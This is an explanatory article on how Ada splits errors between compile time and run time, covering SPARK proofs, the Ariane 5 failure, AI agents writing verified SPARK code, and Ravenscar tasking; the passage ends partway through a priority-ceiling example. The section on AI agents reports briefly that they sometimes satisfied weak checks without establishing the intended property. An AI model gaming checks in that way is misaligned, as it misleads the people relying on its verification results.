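# Ada's split between compile-time and run-time errors, and whether it suits learned components in safety-critical software

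## Which errors Ada catches before a program runs

The US Department of Defense commissioned the programming language Ada in the 1970s for computers inside aircraft, weapons and other machinery. Ada's rules divide programming errors into those the compiler must find before the program runs and those the program must catch while it runs. The question is whether the same division suits a neural network that controls something that can hurt people, since the network's behaviour comes from training and appears nowhere in the source code.

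A team under Jean Ichbiah at Honeywell designed Ada, and its current international standard is Ada 2022. Engineers wrote the flight control software of the Boeing 777 and the Eurofighter Typhoon in Ada, and French high-speed trains use it for in-cab signalling. Such software is safety-critical, meaning that a fault in it can injure or kill, so its makers have to show in advance that it will work correctly.

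Programmers write source code, which is text that a compiler translates into machine instructions. Compile time is the period before the program executes, when the compiler and other tools can examine only the text. Run time is when the program executes on actual values, such as a sensor reading or a pilot's command. A fault found at compile time usually takes a few minutes to fix, but one that isn't found until run time may appear during a test or in flight.

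Much of what Ada can check at compile time depends on types. Take a car that brakes by itself. A neural network reads each camera image and returns the distance to the nearest obstacle, and ordinary Ada code decides from that distance whether to brake. The programmer declares the distance as a whole number of metres from 0 to 200:

```ada
type Metres  is range 0 .. 10_000;
type Seconds is range 0 .. 3_600;

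subtype Distance is Metres range 0 .. 200;
```

The Ada Reference Manual's *Types, Objects, and their Properties* defines a type as a set of values together with the basic operations on them, and a subtype as a type with optional constraints. Metres and Seconds are therefore different types, even though both are whole numbers. Distance is a subtype of Metres, so the program can add a Distance to any other number of metres, but a Distance variable can only hold values up to 200.

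When a running program tries to store 230 in such a variable, it raises an exception. It abandons the statement and jumps to a handler, code the programmer wrote for the case. If the current subprogram has no handler, the exception passes to its caller, and if no caller has one either, the program stops. Stopping is fine on a test bench, but in a car at speed, whether it is safe depends on what takes over.

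A program analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. A sound analysis may still reject a program that would have run correctly. Soundness applies to a particular property, so a compiler's check that an Ada program doesn't mix types is not evidence that the program's values stay within their ranges.

A neural network is a mathematical function that engineers fit to examples instead of writing by hand. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the products and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple function. This is commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 4 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2, the sum is −0.8 and the output is 0. Without ReLU or a similar function, the layers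 would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could only compute straight-line relationships. Training compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The inference code, which does the multiplying and adding, is short and ordinary, and the same code can run a well-trained network or a useless one. The two networks differ in their trained function, the mapping from images to distances that the code computes with a particular set of weights.

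### The Steelman requirements

In the 1970s the Department of Defense was using more than 450 programming languages. In 1975 it started a programme to find or create a single language for embedded systems, and its working group wrote down requirements before anyone designed the language. Drafts circulated as Strawman, Woodenman, Tinman and Ironman. The Department of Defense (1978) issued the Steelman version in June of that year.

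Requirement 1B of Steelman is that the language should "maximize automatic detection of programming errors". The Department of Defense (1977) had used the same words in Ironman seventeen months earlier. Under 1B, programs must contain some redundant information to make this detection possible, but the requirement does not specify when it should happen. For example, the compiler could do without a declaration that a variable holds metres, but the declaration lets it check every later use of the variable. The compiler must report any mismatch and may not try to repair it.

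Requirement 3A makes the language strongly typed. The compiler must be able to determine the type of every variable, expression, function and parameter, so it can catch type errors before the program runs. Requirement 3B allows a value to change type only when the programmer explicitly requests it.

Steelman treated ranges differently. It added requirement 3D, on subtype constraints, after preliminary designs from four contractors had shown the need for it. It encouraged programmers to state such constraints and noted that they help with "provability", an idea that later tools took much further by proving that certain checks can never fail. Ironman had required the range of an integer variable to be determinable at translation time, but Steelman required it to be settled only by the time the program allocates the variable. The program can therefore calculate the limits as it runs, in which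 case the compiler may know neither the value nor the limit it would have to compare.

The requirements therefore left range errors to be detected at run time. Requirement 3-1A makes overflow, where a result is too large for its representation, an exception situation. Requirement 10B lists the errors that a program should be able to detect during execution, including exceeding the specified range of a variable or an array subscript and reading an uninitialised variable. The drafters expected some of these checks to add very high overhead and allowed programmers to switch them off, but warned that suppressing an exception "is not an assertion that the corresponding error will not occur". These requirements were written almost a year before the department chose Ichbiah's design.

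### Four classes of error

*Classification of Errors*, section 1.1.5 of the current Ada Reference Manual, sorts errors by what must detect them. Two of its classes, errors the compiler must detect and errors the running program must detect, were already in the 1983 edition.

An Ada compiler must reject any program that breaks a legality rule. Barnes, in *Safe and Secure Software*, describes a factory program that counts good and faulty items and stops production when either count reaches its limit. In C, the counts and limits are all plain integers, so the compiler accepts a comparison between the count of good items and the limit for bad ones. This mistake is easy to make because the limits are named `g_limit` and `b_limit`, and the letters g and b are next to each other on the keyboard. In Ada, the programmer can declare Goods and Bads as separate types, which makes the comparison illegal,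 so the program does not compile. A few legality rules cover how separately compiled pieces fit together, and a compiler may leave those checks until the pieces are combined, which is still before the program runs.

Where an error depends on values, the compiler inserts a run-time check, a test that raises an exception when it fails. AdaCore's *Exceptions*, a tutorial from the company behind the GNAT compiler, lists fourteen kinds of check that the language defines. Eight of them raise Constraint_Error, including the checks for division by zero, an array index out of bounds and the use of a null pointer. Range checks and overflow checks are easy to confuse. A range check compares a value with the limits of a subtype, such as 0 and 200, while an overflow check compares it with the base range, the usually wider span of numbers that the compiler has chosen to represent the type.

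Another of Barnes's examples shows the difference. A program counts dice throws in an array with places for 2 to 12, and a faulty random number generator produces a 13. The C version calculates where a place for 13 would be and adds one to whatever is stored there, most likely the variable holding the throw. The Ada version raises Constraint_Error. Better still, the programmer can give the throw itself the range 2 to 12. The program then raises the exception as soon as the 13 appears, and the compiler can omit the checks on later uses of the throw as an index, because they are certain to be in range.

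Some errors, called bounded errors, escape both the compiler and the run-time checks, and Ada only limits their possible effects. Ada 95 introduced this category. AdaCore's example is a variable with the range 1 to 10 whose memory holds a 0, perhaps because nobody initialised it. Reading the variable may raise Constraint_Error or Program_Error, or the program may continue with the 0. These are the only permitted outcomes, but the programmer cannot tell in advance which will occur.

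Ada places no such limit on the effects of erroneous execution. AdaCore's example uses Unchecked_Conversion, which reinterprets the bits of one type as another, to force a 0 into the same kind of variable. Execution becomes erroneous when the program uses that variable in an addition. Compilers should raise Program_Error if they detect a bounded error or erroneous execution, but they are not required to detect either. According to GCC's documentation for GNAT, the compiler does not detect every such situation at run time.

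Programmers can also cause erroneous execution by turning checks off. According to GCC's *Controlling Run-Time Checks*, GNAT generates nearly all the checks by default, and one compiler switch turns them off. Barnes calls range checks enormously useful in testing and adds that a production program can do without them. Removing them does make the program faster, but if a value then goes out of range, the language treats the execution as erroneous, and an error that would have raised an exception has unpredictable effects instead. Anyone who switches the checks off in a safety-critical system needs some other reason to believe that they would never have failed.

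### Why a range error usually waits until run time

People who recommend Ada sometimes describe it as a language that catches range violations at compile time. For types the claim holds. The compiler always rejects a program that mixes two types without an explicit conversion. Most range violations depend on values that do not exist until the program runs, and for those the compiler's job is to insert the check. Two lines from the braking program show both cases. `Gap` is a Distance, `Reaction_Time` is in Seconds, and `Output` is the floating-point number that comes out of the network:

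```ada
Gap := Gap + Reaction_Time;   -- rejected by the compiler
Gap := Distance (Output);     -- accepted, checked at run time
```

In the first line, the programmer meant to allow for the driver's reaction time but forgot to multiply it by the speed. The program defines no addition of metres and seconds, so the compiler rejects the line whatever the values are. The programmer can get around this by writing `Metres (Reaction_Time)`, which converts the type and keeps the mistake, but the conversion is then explicit in the code, where a reviewer can see it.

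The second line is legal. If the network returns 200.4, the conversion rounds it to 200 and the program continues, but if it returns 229.7, the conversion rounds it to 230, the range check fails and the program raises Constraint_Error. No compiler could determine in advance which will happen, because the result depends on an image the camera has not taken yet. A more sophisticated compiler would help only up to a point, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether a variable will ever leave its range.

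Even when the compiler can see that a value is out of range, it usually has to accept the program. Under the Ada Reference Manual's *Static Expressions and Static Subtypes*, a value that the compiler can work out for itself is illegal if it falls outside the base range of its type. If the compiler stores Metres in 16 bits, the base range runs from −32,768 to 32,767, so a literal 40,000 is illegal, but `Gap := 230;` is legal. GNAT warns that this assignment will raise Constraint_Error. According to GNAT's *Warning Message Control*, error messages are for illegal programs, and code that is certain to raise an exception gets only a warning.

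Newcomers are puzzled when an Ada compiler accepts a program even though it can determine that an assignment will raise an exception. One of them asked about this in the Ada forum thread *GNAT compiler warning*, and found in the GNAT manual that the programmer may have written the assignment deliberately to raise the exception. Sensible programs also contain statements that look faulty but never execute. For example, a program might divide by a constant that is zero in one configuration, inside a branch that runs only when the constant is not zero. In its standard mode, an Ada compiler must accept every legal program, including these.

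The type check can only tell quantities apart if the programmer has declared them as different types. If the braking program stores both the distance to the obstacle and the distance the car needs to stop in variables of type Metres, the compiler will accept the program even if someone swaps them. Ada by itself also does not detect deadlock at compile time, where two concurrent tasks each wait for the other forever. Ruling that out requires restrictions on how tasks may interact. Finally, if the network returns 150 when the obstacle is 40 metres away, the value has the right type and lies within the range, so neither the compiler nor the range check reports an error, and the car does not brake in time.

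### Does catching errors early pay?

The best-known evidence is old and comes from a company that sold Ada tools. Zeigler (1995), in *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada*, examined the change records of Verdix, which had merged with its competitor Rational the year before. Over a decade, Verdix's programmers had written its compilers and debuggers in a mixture of C and Ada. Largely the same people worked in both languages, with the same debugger and test procedures. Of the 62 contributors, all but one had changed Ada code, and all but one had changed C code.

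| | C | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, without blanks and comments | 1,508,695 | 1,272,771 |
| Bug fixes per new feature | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Bug fixes per 1,000 lines | 9.21 | 4.59 |
| Defects found by customers, per 1,000 lines | 0.676 | 0.096 |
| Approximate cost per line | $10.52 | $6.62 |
| Approximate cost per feature | $299 | $183 |

The gap is widest for defects that reached customers, who found about seven times as many per line in the C code. (Zeigler overstates some of the differences in the text, which gives Ada about 70% fewer internal fixes per line, while the table shows half as many.) The records start only when a programmer checks in a change, so they omit mistakes the compiler had already rejected. We would therefore expect fewer recorded fixes in Ada if the compiler was catching more of the mistakes first. The rough cost figures suggest that this was a real saving, since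 they are based on salaries and so include the time spent getting Ada code to compile.

Zeigler's explanation is "error locality". An error is local in time if someone finds it soon after it is made, and local in space if the error report points to where the mistake is. Programmers get both by stating more of their intentions in the code. This takes more writing, and Ada features did take more lines than C features.

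The result should be discounted for several reasons. Verdix had gone into business convinced that Ada was the best basis for reliable software. No project began independently in both languages. The oldest and largest parts of the product were in C, and one would expect more bugs there anyway. Ada's advantage was smaller on the hardest code, with 0.39 fixes per feature against 0.62 in C. When the company rewrote its optimizer in Ada, critical bugs reported by users over four years fell from 13 to 3, but different people had written the new version from scratch with a different design. Rational was only then converting its C code to ANSI C, the standardised form of the language, which lets the compiler check the arguments of a function call. Zeigler expected ANSI C to provide some of Ada's benefits. He also ranked design, testing and the skill of programmers and managers above the choice of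 language.

*Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council committee's review of the Pentagon's policy on programming languages, accepted that Zeigler had made a strong case for this one project but called the result suggestive, not definitive, for other teams and other kinds of software. The Verdix programmers were unusually able and rarely left. Other figures in the review also favored Ada. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which wrote flight dynamics software for satellites, counted 2.1 defects per thousand delivered lines in Ada between 1988 and 1994, against 4.8 in Fortran. A proprietary database of 190 projects put airborne and spaceborne weapons software at 0.3 defects per thousand lines in Ada, 0.6 in C++ and 0.8 in C, though outsiders could not examine its data. Another proprietary study found Ada and C++ roughly level in telecommunications. The committee thought most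 of this material unscientific but still concluded that Ada code had fewer defects. It found the evidence on cost too weak to conclude that Ada was also cheaper.

That reading seems fair for the languages of the time, but it leaves open how much of the benefit came from compile-time checks. A run-time range check that fails in the first unit test also catches an error early and close to its source. Zeigler cites both Ada's stricter typing and its run-time checks to explain why his colleagues needed fewer hand-written assertions in Ada than in C. None of these studies measured the effects of compile-time and run-time checks separately.

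## How SPARK proves that run-time errors cannot occur

SPARK is a subset of Ada that lets engineers find out before a program runs whether a run-time check could ever fail. This matters in a moving car, where detecting an error does not by itself stop the car. SPARK's analysis tool, GNATprove, tries to prove that every run-time check the compiler would insert holds on every execution. If it succeeds for all of them, the program is free of run-time errors, and engineers who switch the checks off have good reason to believe that none would have failed. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, run-time checks usually add around 10% to a program's running time, and sometimes far more in loops that repeat many times.

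### From source code to formulas

GNATprove works in three stages, called check, flow and proof (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025, *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*).

The check stage rejects code that uses Ada features outside the subset. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* explains why they are left out. With a few marked exceptions, a SPARK function may not change anything while it computes its result, and it must always finish, so that a proof can treat it as a mathematical function. Only one pointer at a time may be used to change a given piece of memory. SPARK also restricts how concurrent tasks interact, and it forbids most aliasing, where two names refer to the same variable. Suppose a procedure sets its first parameter to 0 and then its second to 5. A reader would conclude that the first parameter ends up as 0, but if the caller passes the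 same variable for both, it ends up as 5. A tool that had to allow for this at every call could prove much less. Programmers can still use the forbidden features in parts of the program that they mark as outside SPARK, but GNATprove proves nothing about those parts.

Flow analysis follows the paths through the code and records which variables each path reads and writes. It finds every variable that the program might read before giving it a value. Such a read is a bounded error that an Ada compiler may miss. Flow analysis doesn't track variables' values, so it raises some false alarms. If the braking program sets `Gap` only when a sensor is working and reads `Gap` later, flow analysis reports a problem even if the program never reaches that read with a broken sensor.

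The proof stage turns each check into a proof obligation, a logical formula that must be true for the check to hold on every execution. Some checks come from Ada's own rules, such as those on division and array indexes, while the programmer writes others, according to slides from the University of Edinburgh. AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes the programs involved. GNATprove reads the source with the GNAT compiler's front end, and a component called GNAT2Why translates it into the language of Why3, a verification platform developed mainly at the French research institute Inria. Why3 works backwards from each check, replacing variables with the expressions the program assigned to them, until the formula contains only values the subprogram started with. It then passes the formula to automatic solvers, including Alt-Ergo, Z3, cvc5 and COLIBRI.

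A solver looks for values that satisfy everything known at that point in the program and still make the check fail. If it can show there are none, the obligation is true. If it finds some, GNATprove can print them as a counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, in which case the check stays unproved even though it might be safe. According to AdaCore, solvers typically prove 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically, leaving the rest for manual proof or human review.

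### One obligation with numbers

The braking program needs to know how far the car travels before it stops. A car that slows down by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. In whole numbers, the function might look like this:

```ada
subtype Speed_Range is Integer range 0 .. 70;

function Stopping_Distance (Speed : Speed_Range) return Distance is
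  (Distance (Speed * Speed / 10));
```

The multiplication needs an overflow check, which is easy to prove, since 70 × 70 is only 4,900. The conversion to Distance needs a range check, because a Distance must lie between 0 and 200. The obligation for the range check is:

*For every whole number Speed, if 0 ≤ Speed ≤ 70, then 0 ≤ Speed × Speed / 10 ≤ 200.*

Division of whole numbers in Ada drops the remainder. A speed of 44 gives 1,936 / 10 = 193, which fits, but 45 gives 2,025 / 10 = 202, which doesn't. The formula is therefore false, and GNATprove reports that the range check might fail, for instance when Speed is 45. The programmer can deal with this by adding a precondition, a condition that must hold whenever the program calls the function:

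```ada
function Stopping_Distance (Speed : Speed_Range) return Distance is
  (Distance (Speed * Speed / 10))
with Pre => Speed <= 44;
```

The obligation now covers only speeds from 0 to 44. The result grows with the speed, so it never exceeds 193 and the formula is true. However, AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* warns that solvers can fail even on simple checks that involve multiplication or division. The programmer may then have to help the solver by calling a lemma, a ready-made mathematical fact, from SPARK's library.

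GNATprove has now proved that the function raises no exception, but the function can still return a stopping distance that is slightly too short, because its division drops the remainder. The car needs 193.6 metres to stop from 44 metres per second, and the function returns 193. At 13 metres per second the car needs 16.9 metres, and the function returns 16. No run-time check fails in either case, so no proof obligation exposes the mistake.

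### Who has to keep the precondition

A contract pairs a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, with a postcondition, a condition on the result that the subprogram's body must satisfy. Adding the precondition `Speed <= 44` removed one unproved check from the function but added a condition to prove at every call. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) illustrate this with a string-editing procedure whose precondition is that the position of the character to be replaced lies within the string. For a five-character string, GNATprove proves the precondition for a call with position 2 and reports that it might fail for position 10.

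44 metres per second is about 158 km/h, and some drivers go faster. The code that calls `Stopping_Distance` could test the speed first and do something else above the limit, such as warn the driver. It could also have its own precondition, which makes its callers responsible for the check. Eventually the speed has to come from outside the program, in this case from the speed sensor. At that point somebody has to write a test or give a reason why the car never exceeds 44 metres per second, perhaps because the engine has a limiter. The proof moves the assumption from inside a calculation to a place where people can check it, but doesn't remove it.

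Contracts also let GNATprove analyse each subprogram separately. When it analyses a body, it assumes the precondition and has to prove the postcondition. When it analyses a call, it has to prove the precondition and may then assume the postcondition, without re-analysing the body. A programmer can therefore rewrite a body without invalidating the proofs of its callers, provided the new body still meets the contract.

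The drawback is that the proof cannot use anything missing from the contract. In an example from AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity*, a program sets X to two below the largest possible integer, calls a function `Increment` that adds one, and then adds one more itself. This never overflows. But if `Increment` has no postcondition, GNATprove assumes its result could be any integer and cannot prove that the final addition won't overflow. Writing `Increment` as a single expression, as with `Stopping_Distance`, solves this because GNATprove then uses the expression as the postcondition.

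Loops need similar help because a solver cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of turns. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every turn. If a loop adds up distances of at most 200 metres each, the invariant might be that the total after n turns is at most 200 × n. The solver proves that this holds after the first turn, and that if it holds after one turn, it holds after the next. After 50 turns the total is therefore at most 10,000, which just fits in the type Metres.

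When a check can't fail for a reason outside the code, the programmer can write `pragma Assume`, which gives GNATprove a fact to use without proof. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* gives the example of a counter that increases by one with every clock tick and would eventually overflow. The programmer tells GNATprove to assume that the counter is below its maximum, and explains that the device never stays on long enough to reach it. GNATprove then reports the addition as proved. It will still do so if someone later installs the same software in a device that runs for years, where the assumption may be false.

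### Ariane 5

Something very close to this destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, and their Ada software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One statement converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to the horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. In flight the number grew too large and the conversion raised an exception. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, so the backup unit stopped, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data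 from the active unit as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The conversion was part of a routine that aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine had kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and didn't require this, but its builders left the software unchanged because it worked.

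The engineers had examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of overflow. To keep the processor's workload below 80%, they protected only four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) note in *Design by Contract* that this analysis was right for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

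GNATprove would have generated a proof obligation for the Ariane 5 conversion, but it could not have proved it from the code alone, because the number depended on how the rocket moved. The engineers would have had to supply a limit. If they had taken it from Ariane 4's trajectory, GNATprove would have reported that the conversion could not fail, though the proof would have been valid only for a rocket that flew like Ariane 4. Hyman Rosen made this argument in the Ada newsgroup in 2003, and Hoefler (2003), in *Re: Ariane5 FAQ*, agreed that it was probably true.

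Jézéquel and Meyer thought someone would have noticed the limit if it had been in the code. They wanted a precondition on the conversion, and expected any competent test team to check that every call satisfied it. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted this, because the developers thought the overflow improbable and might never have written the precondition. A reviewer who did see it would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to judge it, and might have been one of the people who had agreed to leave the trajectory out. Garlington also pointed out that the proposed precondition had an upper limit but no lower one, so it would have allowed a large negative number, which causes the same exception.

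SPARK addresses some of these objections. It generates a proof obligation for the conversion whether or not anyone considers overflow likely, and a precondition without a lower limit would have left that obligation unproved. But SPARK could not have supplied the missing trajectory data. Someone still had to compare the limit with the new rocket's trajectory, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and identifying every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies. It also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. For software that many missions share, AdaCore now recommends reading each mission-specific value through a function with a declared range. The proof then holds for every mission whose data stay within that range, and each new team can check its own values against it.

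### Five levels of assurance

What a SPARK proof establishes depends on how much the programmers have specified. AdaCore distinguishes five levels of assurance, each including the guarantees of those below it.

| Level | What it guarantees | Where AdaCore advises using it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | As a step on the way to higher levels |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised variables and no interference between parameters and global variables | As much of the code as possible |
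| Silver | Absence of run-time errors, apart from running out of memory | Critical software, by default |
| Gold | Selected integrity properties, such as a system changing state only in permitted ways | Code responsible for specific safety or security properties |
| Platinum | The code meets its full functional requirements, written as contracts | Small parts with the strictest requirements |

Stone corresponds to GNATprove's check stage and Bronze to flow analysis. Silver, Gold and Platinum all use the same proof machinery but differ in their contracts. With its precondition, `Stopping_Distance` reaches Silver. To bring it closer to Gold, the programmer could add a postcondition that ten times the result is at least Speed × Speed, so that the function never returns too short a distance. GNATprove could not prove this for the code above, because at a speed of 13, ten times the result is 160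 and Speed × Speed is 169. The programmer would then find the rounding mistake and could correct it by adding 9 before dividing by 10, which rounds the result up.

Silver needs few contracts, and good types reduce the number further. Platinum is rare because someone has to turn every requirement into a contract, and some of the proofs will probably need manual work.

### AI agents that write SPARK

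Much of the work of verification is writing contracts and loop invariants and finding out why a proof failed. AI systems can now do a large part of this. Cramer and McIntyre had OpenAI's GPT-4o add missing annotations to existing SPARK programs, and it succeeded on 50.7% of their benchmark. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gave the whole job to AI coding agents, using first GPT-5.5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents started from a published standard or a description in ordinary language, wrote tests, contracts and Ada code, ran GNATprove, and used its error messages to fix their work. A human supervisor reviewed the results and gave strategic hints, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

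The collection contains about 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption, some of it designed to withstand quantum computers, and protocols for secure communication such as TLS and SSH. GNATprove's automatic solvers proved all but a few of the 49,280 proof obligations, and the rest were proved with the interactive prover Isabelle. Of the total, 5,039 obligations belong to a data structure that a person wrote and 44,241 to the agents' code. The proofs show that the code for the hash functions, the AES cipher and X25519 (a function used to agree on keys) computes what a mathematical model specifies. For the post-quantum schemes and the protocols, they show only the absence of run-time errors, and none of the protocols has been proved secure.

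Philipp reports the time and money spent on three modules: two post-quantum schemes, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and a prototype of SSH. Together they took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees. Philipp compares only FrodoKEM with human work. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a similar implementation and prove it free of run-time errors, while supervising the AI agents took about six hours. That is a ratio of 40, and Philipp's conservative estimate is about 20, to allow for reviewing and for preparing the agents' instructions. One module and one junior developer can't establish a general ratio, and Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. Even a much smaller saving would make proof practical for projects that now rely on testing alone.

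One defect that survived proof was in how the code derived SSH session keys. In SSH, both computers derive each key by hashing four items in a fixed order: a shared secret, a hash of the opening exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent swapped the exchange hash and the letter. GNATprove still discharged every obligation, because nobody had stated the correct order as a property to prove. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work, because that part of the protocol doesn't use the derived keys. OpenSSH and the new code then failed to agree on the first encrypted packet.

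The other defect was in FrodoKEM, which encodes a message as a list of numbers. The scheme's parameter set determines how many bits go into each number. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is correct only for the smallest set. Every obligation held, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest set, but the tests for the larger sets exposed the mistake. Elsewhere in the project, the agents sometimes satisfied a weak check without establishing the property it was supposed to test.

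Stronger contracts would not necessarily have caught either defect. An agent that misreads a standard can put the same misreading into the contract and the code, and GNATprove will then correctly prove that the two agree. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, so that the contract and the code come from different sources. Until they do, a person has to compare the contracts with the standard, and this comparison takes up a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce.

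### What a proof takes for granted

The largest assumption behind a SPARK proof is that the specification is correct, but the proof also depends on all the code that GNATprove did not analyse. Most real programs contain some, such as drivers, C libraries or the code that runs a neural network. GNATprove assumes that this code meets its contracts, and uses those contracts to prove the code that calls it. If an unanalysed function is declared to return a value from 0 to 200 but returns 230, the proofs of its callers no longer apply. The proof of a subprogram also no longer applies if unanalysed code calls it without meeting its precondition.

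The proof depends on human judgement wherever programmers have justified checks by hand. A mistaken justification can hide later errors, because GNATprove assumes at each point that all earlier checks have succeeded. If a program makes the same faulty call twice in a row, GNATprove reports only the first, so a reviewer who wrongly dismisses that message unknowingly dismisses the second failure too.

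The proof covers the source code, but the car runs machine code produced by GNAT, which is not a verified compiler and could introduce an error that the source doesn't contain. The engineers must also compile the program with the same behaviour-changing settings they used for the analysis. The processor must carry out instructions correctly and follow the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, and values from sensors must be valid for their types. GNATprove does not check whether the program will run out of memory, so the engineers must check that separately.

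GNATprove may contain mistakes. AdaCore tests it on about 3,600 of its own programs and has confirmed parts of the underlying mathematics with Coq, a separate proof assistant. With each release, it publishes a list of known faults that could hide a real error in a program, along with ways to detect whether a project might be affected. AdaCore also maintains a complete list of the assumptions about everything outside the tool in the user's guide. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* links each assumption on that list to the part of the company's development process that is meant to make it true.

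## How restricted tasking rules out deadlock

A braking program has to process camera images and, far more often, read the wheel-speed sensor. Ada lets the programmer write each job as a task, a sequence of statements that runs concurrently with other tasks and shares memory with them. On a single processor, only one task runs at a time. Each task has a priority, and a task that becomes ready interrupts a running task of lower priority.

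A data race occurs when two tasks access the same variable at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing coordinates them. Ada treats this as erroneous execution. The programmer can mark the variable as atomic, which makes each read and each write indivisible. This removes the data race, but AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile* explains that bad timing can still cause mistakes. If two tasks each add one to an atomic counter that holds 7, both may read 7 and write 8, leaving the count one short.

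A protected object prevents this. It combines data with the only operations that can access them. While one task is changing the data, no other task can read or change them. If adding one is an operation of a protected object, the second task cannot read the counter until the first has written 8.

### Two tasks that stop each other

Protected objects make tasks wait, which creates the possibility of deadlock: a group of tasks block each other permanently because each needs something that another one holds. Suppose the braking program has a protected object `Obstacle` for the distance and another, `Vehicle`, for the speed. Each passes its latest number on to the other:

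```ada
protected body Obstacle is
   procedure Update (D : Distance) is
   begin
      Gap := D;
      Vehicle.Note_Gap (D);       -- enters Vehicle from inside Obstacle
   end Update;
   ...
end Obstacle;

protected body Vehicle is
   procedure Update (S : Speed_Range) is
   begin
      Speed := S;
      Obstacle.Note_Speed (S);    -- enters Obstacle from inside Vehicle
   end Update;
   ...
end Vehicle;
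```

The task `Camera`, with priority 5, calls `Obstacle.Update`, and the task `Wheels`, with priority 7, calls `Vehicle.Update`. The program compiles because the types match and Ada allows calls from one protected object to another. Unless the program specifies a locking policy, the compiler's makers choose one, and they may use simple locks.

With simple locks, Camera enters Obstacle and stores the distance. Before it leaves, a sensor reading arrives, and Wheels interrupts Camera, enters Vehicle and tries to enter Obstacle. Wheels has to wait because Camera holds Obstacle. Camera then resumes and tries to enter Vehicle, which Wheels holds, so neither task ever runs again. No run-time check has failed, so the program raises no exception, and the car keeps using an old distance and speed. The deadlock occurs only if the reading arrives within a span of a few instructions, so months of testing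 may not reveal it.

### What Ravenscar and Jorvik forbid

Makers of critical software traditionally avoided such problems by writing one loop that called procedures in a fixed order, without using tasks. Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega (2017), in *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*, call this approach easy to analyse but inflexible, and difficult to design for anything beyond moderate complexity. In April 1997 a workshop in Ravenscar, Yorkshire, defined an alternative, a subset of Ada's tasking features small enough to analyse. This subset, the Ravenscar Profile, later became part of the Ada standard, and a program adopts it with `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);`.

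Under Ravenscar, all tasks exist from the start and run forever, and the program can't abort them or change their assigned priorities. An analysis tool therefore has a complete list of tasks and can trace which protected objects each one calls. If new tasks could appear at any time, nobody could calculate in advance how much processor time the program needs.

The profile also forbids the rendezvous, in which one task calls another directly and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The length of the wait depends on what the other task is doing, and two tasks that call each other at the same time wait forever. Ravenscar tasks must communicate through shared objects instead. A protected object may have only one entry, an operation whose caller waits until a condition is true. Only one task may wait there at a time, and the condition must be a single true-or-false value. The profile also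 forbids pausing a task for a set length of time, such as a tenth of a second, so the programmer must specify the time at which the task should wake. Otherwise, another task could interrupt after the program has calculated the length of the pause but before the pause begins, making the first task wake late.

Ada 2022 added a looser profile, Jorvik, which permits such pauses, several entries per object, queues of waiting tasks and more complicated conditions. AdaCore's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021) describes a shared buffer with two entries, one where tasks wait to add items while the buffer is full and one where they wait to remove items while it is empty. Ravenscar programmers have to build this less directly. AdaCore intends Jorvik for real-time and embedded programs that don't need the most stringent safety analysis, and still recommends Ravenscar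 for those that do. Jorvik keeps the fixed set of tasks, the ban on rendezvous and the locking policy that prevents the deadlock between Camera and Wheels.

### The priority ceiling protocol

That policy is the priority ceiling protocol. Every protected object has a ceiling, a number at least as high as the priority of any task that calls it. While a task is inside the object, it runs at the ceiling priority. A task that enters Vehicle from inside Obstacle arrives with Obstacle's ceiling, so Vehicle's ceiling must be at least as high. Since Vehicle also calls Obstacle, the two ceilings have to be equal. With both at 10, the same events unfold differently:

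1. Camera enters Obstacle, and its priority rises from 5 to 10.
2. The sensor reading arrives and Wheels becomes ready, but its priority is 7, so it cannot interrupt.
3. Camera enters Vehicle. The object is free, because no other task that uses it has been able to run.
4. Camera leaves both objects and its priority drops back to 5. Wheels now interrupts it and finds both objects free.

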